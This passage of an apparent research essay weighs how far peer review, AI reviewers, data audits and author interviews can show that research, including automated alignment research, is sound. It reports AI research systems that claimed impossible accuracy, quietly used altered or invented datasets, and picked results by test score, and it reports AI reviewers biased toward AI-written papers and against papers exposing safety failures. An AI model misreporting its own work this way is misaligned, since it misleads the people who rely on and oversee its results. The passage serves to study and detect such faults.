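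About 47 per cent of the study's 4,407 advertised titles ended up in IEEE proceedings. This isn't an acceptance rate, because a mill can send a paper to one conference after another until it gets in, or advertise authorship of a paper that a conference has already accepted. A mill can also change a title before publication, which would prevent a match. The sale of authorship doesn't prove that the research is wrong, although Abalkina and colleagues found other irregularities in the papers, including manipulated citations and problems with the content.

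These papers may not have fooled anyone. One advertisement in *BuyTheBy* (2026), a dataset of 18,710 paper-mill offers, guaranteed that a database would index the paper and promised acceptance within 45 to 60 days. A seller who can promise that presumably knows the conference accepts nearly everything, or has an arrangement with someone there. The New York Times (2025) reports that mills sometimes offer bribes to get papers published. Local contractors organised many of the affected conferences, and IEEE usually inspects their reviewing only when a problem arises, according to *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发* (李, 2026), a retelling of a news story from *Science*.

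Papers from paper mills are therefore weak evidence about what an honest and competent reviewer can detect, but better evidence about how much the label "peer reviewed" guarantees. A reader who knows only that a paper appeared in reviewed proceedings can't tell whether anyone qualified read it. At a few conferences, more than a fifth of the papers seem to have been for sale.

### Invented references at selective conferences

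Selective venues miss some faults too. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the references in 4,841 of the papers that NeurIPS accepted for 2025. The Decoder reports that GPTZero found at least 100 references to works that don't exist, in 51 papers, or about 1 per cent of those it checked. One paper cited "John Doe and Jane Smith". At least three reviewers had assessed each paper, and the conference had rejected about three-quarters of its submissions.

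Untraceable references are a recent problem. Pearson, Garcia de Gonzalo and their co-authors (2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four leading conferences on high-performance computing. They found no untraceable references in the 2021 papers, but 2 to 6 per cent of the 2025 papers had them, depending on the conference. None of those papers' authors had disclosed using AI to produce references, although all four conferences required disclosure. In medicine and biology the rate is lower but rising quickly. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit which found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

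An invented reference doesn't make a paper's main result wrong, and reviewers may reasonably spend their time on the experiments instead. They may also have caught many other invented references before publication. But anyone could have found the ones they missed with a quick search, and these appeared in venues that nobody would call predatory. The misses also fit the argument that reviewers are better at spotting the mistakes people make than the ones machines make. Before language models, authors might misquote a paper or get its year wrong, but they rarely cited one that didn't exist, so reviewers had little reason to check.

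Replacing the human reviewers with AI would not automatically solve the problem, because AI reviewers have also accepted fabricated papers.

### Missing controls and good faith

Hoaxes and paper mills are limited evidence of how often reviewers miss fakes, because most of the successes came from weak venues and reports of published fakes leave out the ones that reviewers stopped. A rejected hoax is also less newsworthy than an accepted one, so people probably hear about an unrepresentative sample.

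The planted-error experiments avoid these problems. They took place at respectable journals with their usual reviewers, and the experimenters counted everyone who replied, whether they found nothing or a great deal. The experimenters also measured how often reviewers found each error, instead of recording a single verdict on the whole paper. We can therefore tell whether a reviewer missed the fault or an editor ignored the review, which is impossible with most hoaxes.

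Like the hoaxes, the planted-error studies included no control papers without serious faults. Emerson and colleagues compared two versions of a paper, but both contained the planted errors. Without controls, it is impossible to calculate a likelihood ratio directly. In the *BMJ* trial, 24 per cent of untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second paper. If the same reviewers would have spared 60 per cent of sound papers, the ratio would be 2.5 and their verdict would be useful. At 30 per cent, the ratio would be 1.25 and their verdict would be of very little use to an editor.

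Reviewers normally trust authors to have done the work they describe, so a hoax based on fabricated work is a somewhat unfair test of reviewers' scientific judgement. The planted errors were a fairer test because they were mostly faults of method and reasoning that an honest author could have made. Reviewers could find them without suspecting anyone of dishonesty, but still missed about two-thirds of them.

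For a system that might invent results, as early versions of the AI Scientist did, the relevant test is whether reviewers can catch invented results from the manuscript alone, even though that test is unfair to them. Studies that plant errors in a manuscript measure how well reviewers read it, but catching invented results usually requires the data and code as well.

### Planting errors in alignment papers

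A sensitivity of 30 per cent can't be applied directly to alignment research, because it comes from medical reviewers who spent about two hours on reports of clinical trials, most of them more than 20 years ago. Alignment specialists who spend two weeks on a paper that will influence the release of a model might do much better, or they might do worse, because clinical trials have well-established rules and alignment experiments mostly don't. An experiment could show whether they do better or worse than the medical reviewers.

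The experiment would start with alignment papers whose data and code other researchers had already checked, giving good reason to believe they were sound. The experimenters would plant one serious fault in some copies. Specialists would then review the papers under realistic conditions, knowing that some of the season's papers were tests but not which ones. Comparing how often reviewers accepted the sound and faulty copies would give the likelihood ratio directly.

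The faults should differ in how easy they are to find. One copy of a paper on sycophancy might claim that a method works for all chatbots when the table covers a single model. Another might describe the test questions as new when the data files show that half of them came from the training set. In a third, the model might be able to detect from the wording of the questions that it was being tested, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Reviewers who have only the manuscript could find the overstated claim, but not the leaked questions. They might read the artificial wording and still miss the problem, because recognising it takes judgement about what the experiment means.

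That last kind of fault is the most important for Bowkis and colleagues, and the hardest to plant. Experts may not agree that it is a fault. The experimenters could partly avoid this problem by using mistakes that the field has already made and corrected. They would look for a past result that specialists believed until a later experiment overturned it, and give the original paper to researchers who didn't know the later work. This wouldn't cover undiscovered mistakes, which worry Bowkis and colleagues most.

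The experiment would need to be fairly large, but not impossibly so. To estimate sensitivity to within about ten percentage points, it would need 80 to 100 reviews for each type of fault, spread over several papers so that the result didn't depend on the peculiarities of one. Three types of fault and a set of sound copies would require up to 400 reviews in total. The *BMJ* collected more than that for each of its first papers, but it had a much larger pool of reviewers than alignment research has, and it asked for two hours of their time instead of two weeks.

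Some of the faults should also come from machines. People who plant errors tend to choose ones they can imagine making themselves, and reviewers may already know how to find those. A developer that inspects the work of its automated researchers will collect their real mistakes, along with the convincing manuscripts the systems wrote around them. Giving those manuscripts to specialists who hadn't seen the inspection would show how many of the mistakes a reader could have caught.

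## How far reviewers agree with one another

Planting errors takes a lot of work, and it tests reviewers only on errors that somebody thought of. Conference organisers can instead send the same paper to two separate groups of reviewers and compare the verdicts, without needing to know whether the paper is sound. This measures only agreement, but how often the groups agree limits how accurate they can be.

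### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated judgements of the same thing agree, and validity is how closely a judgement matches the truth. Two people who measure a child's height with a tape will get nearly the same answer, so height would be a very reliable but invalid test of mathematical talent.

High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, but low reliability rules out high validity. To see why, split a committee's average score for a paper into two parts. One part is what any committee drawn from the same pool of reviewers would tend to give the paper. The other is the luck of who happened to review it. If the luck of one committee is independent of the luck of another, the correlation between their scores equals the first part's share of the variance, which is the reliability. Luck carries no information about the paper, so the score can't follow the paper's quality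 more closely than it follows the first part. This gives the limit

correlation with true quality ≤ √reliability

A reliability of 0.25, for example, caps the correlation with quality at 0.5.

### The NeurIPS experiments

The largest test of this kind, at NeurIPS in 2021, also supplied the human error rates in Yamada and colleagues' comparison. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe how they picked 10 per cent of submissions at random, assigned each one twice the usual number of reviewers, and divided those reviewers between two copies of the paper. Neither committee knew the other existed. The results cover the 882 papers still under consideration when authors received their first reviews.

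Both committees accepted 99 of the papers, and they disagreed on 203, or 23.0 per cent of the total. If each had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1 per cent. Their decisions matched more often than chance would predict, but were closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 per cent.

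The split rate slightly understates disagreement because it includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, which couldn't produce a split. Huang (2026) leaves them out in *The Review Lottery* and gets 26.6 per cent.

The committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. A committee's average score could therefore correlate with the true quality of that year's submissions at no more than about 0.77, the square root of 0.586. Even at that limit, about 41 per cent of the variation in scores would be luck.

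Individual reviewers are much less reliable than committees. Huang calculates that a correlation of 0.586 between committees implies a reliability of about 0.26 for a single reviewer if committees had four members, or 0.32 if they had three. The ceilings for a single reviewer are then 0.51 and 0.57. Raising the ceiling to 0.9 would take roughly nine to twelve independent reviewers per paper.

The first NeurIPS experiment, in 2014, was smaller but gave very similar results, which Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*.

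| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between average scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

The figures don't support many researchers' belief that reviewing became more arbitrary between the two experiments, as submissions grew more than fivefold. However, the 2014 sample is too small to rule out a modest change.

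Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 conference, also fitted a model that divides each score into the quality that all reviewers see, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed leniency, personal opinion made up about half of the variation. This may overstate how much reviewers agree. If individual reviewers shared the other half, the average scores of three reviewers should have correlated at about 0.75 between committees, but they correlated at 0.55.

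Discussion may explain part of the gap. Reviewers on the same committee read one another's comments and tend to agree more afterward, which makes them look more reliable than two reviewers who hadn't conferred. Discussion doesn't seem to bring them much closer to reviewers on other committees. In 2021 the correlation between committees was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment in 2025 or 2026, and Huang describes 2014 and 2021 as the only direct measurements. Huang instead estimated disagreement from public scores, using nearly 135,000 ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 to simulate a second committee for each paper. He estimated that the second committee would have changed between 20 and 25 per cent of decisions, with no clear trend. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because when Huang applied the method to the conditions of the 2021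 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted that the committees would disagree on 21.9 per cent of papers, and they actually disagreed on 26.6 per cent.

### Scores and citations

Validity could be anywhere below the ceiling of 0.77, including zero. Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with the number of citations each submission had received seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

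That conclusion is plausible, but the contrast partly reflects how the conference chose the papers. Accepted papers had all scored fairly well, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. In addition, citations measure influence, and researchers can cite an unsound paper for years. Comparing scores with the results of rerunning each paper's experiments would be a much better test of whether reviewers can recognise sound work.

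Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. If they are right, reviewers' confidence will be a poor guide to papers by language models, which can write clearly about anything.

### Journals, grants and resubmitted papers

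Reviewers in other fields don't agree any better. The usual measure is kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering more than 19,000 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17. The equivalent figure for NeurIPS 2021 is about 0.35, but it measures agreement between whole committees, which average out some of their members' quirks.

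Grant reviewers may agree even less. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found essentially no agreement among those who read the same application. All 25 had eventually won funding, though, so the reviewers were being asked to rank good proposals, and NeurIPS committees also did badly at ranking good papers.

A more famous study is often cited as evidence that the outcome of journal review is a matter of chance. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious institutions, replaced the names and affiliations with invented ones, and resubmitted them to the journals that had recently published them. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts that only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went through review again, and the journals rejected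 eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

The study had no control group of papers resubmitted under their original names. The reviewers may therefore have been inconsistent, or they may have judged the same work more harshly because it came from unfamiliar authors and institutions. The sample of nine papers is also tiny. These journals rejected about 80 per cent of submissions, and if they had decided at random at that rate, they would have rejected at least eight of the nine about 44 per cent of the time. If each paper had instead had a 50 per cent chance of rejection, which is about how often accepted NeurIPS papers fail a second review, the chance of that result would be only 2 per cent. So the journals seem to have been less consistent than NeurIPS committees, but prestige could account for the difference.

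### What the committees disagree about

A split decision doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions, and many papers near the cutoff could reasonably go either way. In 2021, area chairs marked decisions that they would have been happy to change. If these cases count as agreement, the split rate falls from 23.0 to 16.0 per cent. When Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the chairs of split papers what the other committee had written, 48 per cent of the responses described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement.

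Researchers also disagree about how important a paper is, and there may be no right answer. In a survey of NeurIPS authors in the same year, people who had written several papers together disagreed about a third of the time over which was better. They knew the work thoroughly, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

The two committees were fairly consistent about the weaker submissions. A paper that one committee rejected had about a one in seven chance of being accepted by the other. They rarely agreed on the best papers. One committee chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. The agreement on weaker submissions is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants to know whether a paper is sound, since rejecting bad work matters more than ranking good work. The 2021 form also asked for a single overall rating, which mixed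 soundness with novelty and importance. Reviewers may agree more about soundness than about the overall rating.

There is some evidence against this. In some of the split cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The conference normally accepted a paper in the experiment if either committee wanted it, but the organisers rejected four such papers because of a flaw they considered fatal. One committee had selected one of the four for a special presentation. An ordinary conference has no second committee, so these papers would probably have been published. The count doesn't include flaws that neither committee noticed.

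The text of the reviews also suggests that reviewers' disagreement extends to soundness. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to split the public reviews from the 2021 experiment into separate points and match them between committees. One committee raised about 40 per cent of the other's general judgements, such as that a method was incremental, but only 31 per cent of the concrete points that someone could check in the paper. Overall, a single reviewer raised about a fifth of the issues that a paper's reviewers found between them. Two reviewers who mention different problems aren't necessarily contradicting each other, but a developer who relies on one committee will miss most of what another would have said.

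### Agreement on the wrong answer

More agreement among reviewers would not necessarily make peer review better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could be perfectly consistent if both accepted the papers with the most references. They also suggest that, if reviewers are going to make errors, it may be better for the errors to vary, so that the same kind of good paper isn't rejected every time.

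In the earlier calculation of the ceiling, the part of the score that all committees share may consist only of true quality, or it may also include a taste for confident prose or an assumption that everyone in the field makes. The table compares two cases in which committees agree equally well. In the first, they share only a correct perception of soundness. In the second, soundness accounts for a third of what they share, and something unrelated accounts for the rest.

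| What committees share | Reliability, one committee | Correlation with soundness, one committee | Reliability, average of ten | Correlation with soundness, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness only | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| One-third soundness | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

The two cases have the same reliability figures, but they are not identical. Adding reviewers removes the luck but leaves the shared error, so in the second case the correlation with soundness cannot exceed 0.58.

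The NeurIPS reviews offer weak evidence that agreement between reviewers is a poor sign of accuracy in practice. For 101 of the papers, Liu, Guo and colleagues had a language model check the reviewers' criticisms against the text. The papers clearly contradicted 18 per cent of the concrete criticisms. Criticisms that both committees had raised were right no more often, and wrong no less often, than those that only one had raised. However, the model read the final versions of the papers, and authors may have added things that reviewers had correctly called missing. This could explain the lack of difference only if authors fixed shared criticisms more often than others, which they may well have done, since an author who hears the same complaint twice has more reason to act on it.

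### How well AI reviewers agree

*APRES* (2026) imitated the NeurIPS experiment with committees of language models. These committees agreed with one another more often than the human committees had, which can make AI reviewers look very reliable. But agreement was less dependable between models from different families, and some of those pairs did worse than a random baseline.

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, which gave 150 ICLR 2027 submissions to six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When asked for a rating alone, Sonnet reached a different verdict the second time on only 6 per cent of papers. But correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, so the models can't all be right, even if each is consistent with itself. Haiku, the strictest, rated 7 per cent of the papers a weak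 accept or better, while the most lenient models rated 99 per cent that highly.

Different models can also share errors. Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. The correlation with human scores should have been about 0.36 (√(0.49 × 0.26)) if agents and humans were measuring the same quality with independent errors and a human reviewer's reliability were about 0.26. The shortfall suggests that the agents share something that people don't, although with 60 papers the shortfall could be due to chance.

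In the real reviews from that conference, the average human score also predicted acceptance better than the average AI score did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted one had the higher average human score 82 per cent of the time and the higher average AI score 71 per cent of the time. People wrote most of the reviews, which made the human averages less noisy and probably exaggerated the gap.

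AI reviewers look better in other tests. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025, later revised with 2026 models) found correlations with human scores of 0.40 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.53 for GPT-5.5 and 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sample contained 50 clearly accepted and 50 clearly rejected papers but no borderline ones, which makes agreement easier.

The AAAI conference attached an AI review to every paper that went through full review for its 2026 meeting. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 5,834 survey responses, conference participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Baumann and colleagues note that participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. An AI reviewer can evidently be useful for finding specific mistakes even if its overall score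 is a poor guide.

The models' overall scores tend to be inaccurate because many models rarely give bad marks. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected about 25,000 sets of ratings from scientists on AI-generated hypotheses related to their own papers. No AI judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models rated nearly everything as moderately good. These were mostly models from 2025, and some newer ones are stricter, as Haiku and Sonnet were in the ICLR 2027 test.

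### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

An automated pipeline often uses one model to write papers and a similar one to judge them, so favouritism between models would matter a great deal. Li and colleagues tested for it by having an AI system write a paper on the same topic as each of 100 human papers submitted to ICLR. All three AI reviewers gave the AI papers higher average scores, by 0.14 to 0.33 points out of 10. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI paper in 47 per cent of the pairs and the human one in 19 per cent.

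To save money, Li and colleagues had the AI system predict the results of its experiments instead of running them. They limited the predicted improvements to the size of those in the matching human papers, so the AI papers didn't gain an advantage by claiming larger ones. But none of the AI papers was sound, because nobody had run the experiments. The three reviewers accepted 56 to 71 per cent of them, compared with 47 to 49 per cent of the human papers. Even if every human paper was sound, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance was between about 0.7 and 0.8. A ratio below 1 means that acceptance should have lowered a reader's confidence that a paper was sound.

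Human reviewers might not have done much better, since invented results don't show in a manuscript. Li and colleagues gave the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers most favoured the AI paper to people who didn't know who had written each paper. These people preferred the human paper in 57 per cent of judgements and the AI paper in 33 per cent. With only 30 judgements, the preference could easily be chance, and these were the pairs where the AI reviewers were most likely to have gone wrong. The check suggests that people don't share the AI reviewers' preference, but it doesn't show that they can spot papers with invented results.

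Evidence from real conferences is more reassuring about favouritism, though not about AI reviewing. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs. Reviewers who had used a language model seemed especially kind to papers whose authors had also used one, but most of this effect disappeared in comparisons between reviews of the same paper. AI-assisted reviewers were lenient towards weak papers in general, and a larger share of the AI-assisted papers were weak. GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote reviews without human involvement and gave almost every paper a 6 or 7, whatever its quality.

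Telling an AI reviewer that a machine did the work lowers the rating it gives. Leysen and colleagues changed only the statement in which authors disclose their use of AI. When the statement said that AI had done everything, all six models rated the same paper lower on average, by 0.2 to 4.1 points out of 10. Three of them also gave significantly lower ratings when an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' supervision. Some doubt about such papers may be justified, but the reviewers hadn't checked any code or data. Authors could also avoid the lower rating by lying about their use of AI.

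For alignment research, the most worrying bias in AI reviewers may be against papers that expose failures, such as studies of jailbreaks or unfair treatment. Li and colleagues compared papers that had received the same scores from human reviewers, and all three AI reviewers rated the papers about failures 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers that propose new methods. Because the three models share this bias, a developer would not notice it by comparing their reviews. A pipeline that kept only the papers they rated highly would tend to keep reports that a safety method works and discard reports that it doesn't.

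## What checkers find in the records and by repeating the work

Adding reviewers, human or AI, doesn't help catch a fault that leaves no trace in the manuscript. A checker who has the data and code, or who repeats the experiment, might find it. Several journals and research groups have measured how much difference these checks make.

### The patients behind the averages

Carlisle, an editor at the medical journal *Anaesthesia*, checked all 526 randomised trials submitted to it over about three years (*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, 2020). For 373 he had only the manuscript and related documents, such as the registered protocol. For the other 153 he also had a spreadsheet with a row of measurements for each patient.

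| What Carlisle had | Trials | Share with false data | Share he considered fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript only | 373 | 2% | 1% |
| Manuscript and patient data | 153 | 44% | 26% |

Carlisle counted data as false whether or not anyone had lied. False data included graphs copied from other papers, impossible values, wrong calculations and blocks of numbers repeated within a spreadsheet. The fatally flawed "zombie" trials were those he thought a journal would have had to retract.

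A manuscript gives a checker far less data than a spreadsheet does. It typically summarises about five patient characteristics, such as age and height, as averages and spreads, whereas the median spreadsheet had about 4,500 cells. Carlisle had a statistical test for suspicious averages, but 61 of the 73 trials with false data passed it. With a spreadsheet he could colour the cells by value, sort the rows, and look for repeated sequences or odd patterns in the final digits. He had edited one trial through five revisions before the journal published it. When he later saw its 536 rows of data and sorted them by age, height and weight, he found several copied segments.

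The table probably overstates the effect of having the data, because Carlisle didn't request them at random. Until March 2019 he asked only when something had made him suspicious, such as an incredible result or an author with a history of false data. The journal then began to ask routinely for the data behind manuscripts from the countries that submitted the most: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

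A fairer comparison includes every trial from those seven countries before and after the change, with or without a spreadsheet. Carlisle's figures by country show that he found false data in 12 of 184 trials (7 per cent) before the change and in 50 of 126 (40 per cent) after it. If the true rate stayed the same, then before the change he missed about five in six of the bad trials he would have caught under the new policy. The trials may have got worse, or he may have looked harder, but neither seems likely to explain a sixfold rise.

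His suspicions were also a weak guide to which data were false. Half of the 16 spreadsheets he requested before the change contained false data, compared with about 43 per cent of those he received afterwards, when the journal chose which data to request mainly by country. Sixteen is a small number, but these figures give little evidence that an experienced editor can tell from the manuscript which data to ask for.

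All of this depends on the opinion of one man, Carlisle, who knew which country each trial came from and usually couldn't confirm that the data were false. He also missed some cases until he looked at a spreadsheet for the second or third time, so the true rate may be higher than 44 per cent. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes a more even-handed policy that *Anaesthesia* tried later. For nine months from June 2023, the journal asked for patient data and statistical code for every trial it sent to reviewers.

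### The logs behind machine-written papers

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, made a similar comparison for AI research systems. They tested the version of the AI Scientist that wrote the workshop paper, along with another open-source system called Agent Laboratory, and looked for four faults:

- choosing easy benchmarks, which makes a method look better than it is;
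- data leakage, where information from the test set gets into training;
- misusing metrics, for example by reporting only the most flattering one;
- post-hoc selection, where a system tries many methods on the test data and reports the one that did best.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it before. A model had to decide whether a string of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule. In some datasets they secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the labels, so no legitimate method could be expected to score above 80 or 70 per cent respectively. A much higher score would show that something had gone wrong.

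Neither system trained on the test data. But in three of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist reported an accuracy of 100 per cent, well above the ceiling. It had sometimes used only part of the assigned dataset or made up a new one, and its papers didn't always disclose this. A reader who didn't know about the reversed labels would have seen an excellent result.

Post-hoc selection was a more consistent problem. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments, ranked by their results on training and validation data, which researchers can legitimately use to choose between methods. They then swapped the test scores so that the worst-ranked experiment had the best test score. The AI Scientist never picked that experiment before the swap, but picked it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

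Choosing the method with the best test score inflates the reported result, even if every experiment is otherwise sound. Suppose 20 methods are equally good and their test scores differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of the 20 will score, on average, about 3.7 points above its true level. Someone with the logs can count the other 19 methods and correct for this.

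Luo and colleagues then measured how much the records help a checker. For each fault, they assembled 200 examples, half with the fault and half without, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the fault was present. It judged each example once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. For post-hoc selection, it was right 53.5 per cent of the time from the paper alone, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and 70.0 per cent of the time with the logs and code. The share of faulty examples it caught rose from 32 to 67 per cent, with hardly any increase in false alarms.

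The table gives these figures for all four faults. It also gives the likelihood ratio of a clean verdict, which is the share of faultless projects the checker passed divided by the share of faulty projects it passed.

| Fault | Sensitivity, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Ratio, paper alone | Sensitivity, with records | False alarms, with records | Ratio, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
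| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 1.5 | 87% | 42% | 4.5 |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 0.8 | 83% | 22% | 4.6 |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 1.0 | 76% | 29% | 3.0 |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 1.1 | 67% | 27% | 2.2 |

The AI Scientist's workshop paper had a data leakage fault. When checkers saw only a paper, a verdict that it had no leakage was no evidence that it was clean. When they also had the records, the same verdict was stronger evidence than acceptance by a human NeurIPS committee, which had a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, though it was evidence only about leakage.

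The checker was a small, cheap model from 2025, and current models would probably do much better. But in other ways the test was easier than real checking. Luo and colleagues told the checker which fault to look for each time. Leaks and misused metrics were rare in the real output, so the researchers planted examples by hand and, for the leaks, edited the logs to match. A system that left a run out of its logs would be harder to catch. The false alarm rate also averaged 30 per cent. If one project in ten had a given fault, more than three-quarters of the checker's alarms would be false, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

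Even so, Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with machine-written papers, and the case for this is strong because automated systems can easily save both.

### Asking the author

Some manuscripts reach reviewers with instructions to their own authors still in them. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten preprints that contain blank placeholders or describe some of their results as hypothetical. One has a note on five of its tables to replace the simulated values with real ones. Shah does not claim that AI wrote these papers or that anyone meant to deceive, but it is hard to believe that all the authors had read them.

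Shah is also an editor in chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). *AI代写论文露馅？顶刊主编一问，作者啥都答不上来*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (2026), reports that in August 2026 he picked ten submissions that were already heading for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one didn't turn up. Of the seven he met, three couldn't answer basic questions, such as where the paper supported a claim in its abstract. Another three could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. Two authors who had failed to answer basic questions later sent written replies, which a detection program classified as entirely AI-generated.

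Only one author answered everything, and Shah found a major error in a main conclusion of that paper, which the author then acknowledged. He rejected all ten papers but invited this author to correct the error and resubmit. The trial can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because the sample was small and editors already considered the papers weak. It does include one author who understood the work and still made a major error.

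The interviews took Shah 20 to 25 hours, too long for a journal that now rejects about half of its submissions without review, so he and his colleagues designed an automated exam. In *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026), 31 researchers answered eight questions about a paper of their own and eight about an unfamiliar paper, with 15 minutes for each set. A language model wrote the questions and marked the answers. The questions covered, for instance, why the authors had made a choice that the paper didn't explain, or under what conditions the method would fail.

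The researchers averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen attempt on a researcher's own paper has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen attempt on an unfamiliar one. The exam separates the two kinds of attempt well for its length, but the best cutoff would still fail about one in five genuine authors. Many participants complained about the marking, and one scored badly on a question about something they had invented. TMLR nevertheless plans to use the system from January 2027. Its editors say in *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) that they will require some authors to take an interview before their papers go to full review.

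Payan and colleagues want to know whether authors have the "capacity to verify" their work, meaning the knowledge and reasoning needed to assess it critically. They note that an author with this capacity may not have used it, and can still fabricate data.

An exam like this would reveal even less about an AI author. A person who can explain why an experiment used one statistical test instead of another has probably thought about it. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for a choice in almost any paper, including one it has never seen. This is one reason Payan and colleagues want people to take the exam under supervision. The model's explanation also may not be the actual reason for the choice, especially if a different copy of the model ran the experiment.

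Questioning an AI system could still be useful if someone compares its answers with the records. A checker might ask how many runs it discarded and what they showed, then count the runs in the logs. A wrong answer would be a good reason to look more closely. Questioning the people who intend to rely on the paper may be more useful, though. If nobody at a company can explain why an automated study supports releasing a model, the company isn't ready to rely on that study.

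### Rerunning the analysis

A checker reproduces a result by rerunning the same code on the same data, and replicates it by repeating the study with new data or, in machine learning, with new models or settings. Researchers don't always use the words this way, but the difference matters because the two checks find different faults.

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Gay, Miske and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. Only 24 per cent of the papers had data available, but the team rebuilt the datasets for another 38 from their original sources. It tested 143 papers and reproduced 53.6 per cent of them precisely and 73.5 per cent at least approximately, which could mean an effect within 15 per cent of the published one. If the available datasets it didn't test would have reproduced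 at the same rate, only about 16 per cent of the original 600 papers could have been precisely reproduced.

Newer papers, and those from journals that require data sharing, did better. But sharing the final dataset doesn't ensure that others can reproduce the results. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project in which 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. They fully reproduced 58.2 per cent when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4 per cent when they started from the raw data, where another 37.3 per cent failed completely.

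Most of the problems came from steps the authors took before the main analysis, such as cleaning the data, excluding participants and constructing variables. These steps can easily change a result, yet a published paper may describe them in a single sentence. The equivalent in an AI system's research records would be the script that selects and filters the test questions. A checker who receives only the finished test set can't see which questions the system removed.

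AI agents have become good at reproducing a paper's results from its code and data. CORE-Bench, which Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests this by having an agent run the code and answer questions about the output. The best agent at the time passed 21 per cent of the hardest tasks. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 passed about 95 per cent once people had corrected mistakes in the automatic grading, and Kapoor declared the benchmark solved.

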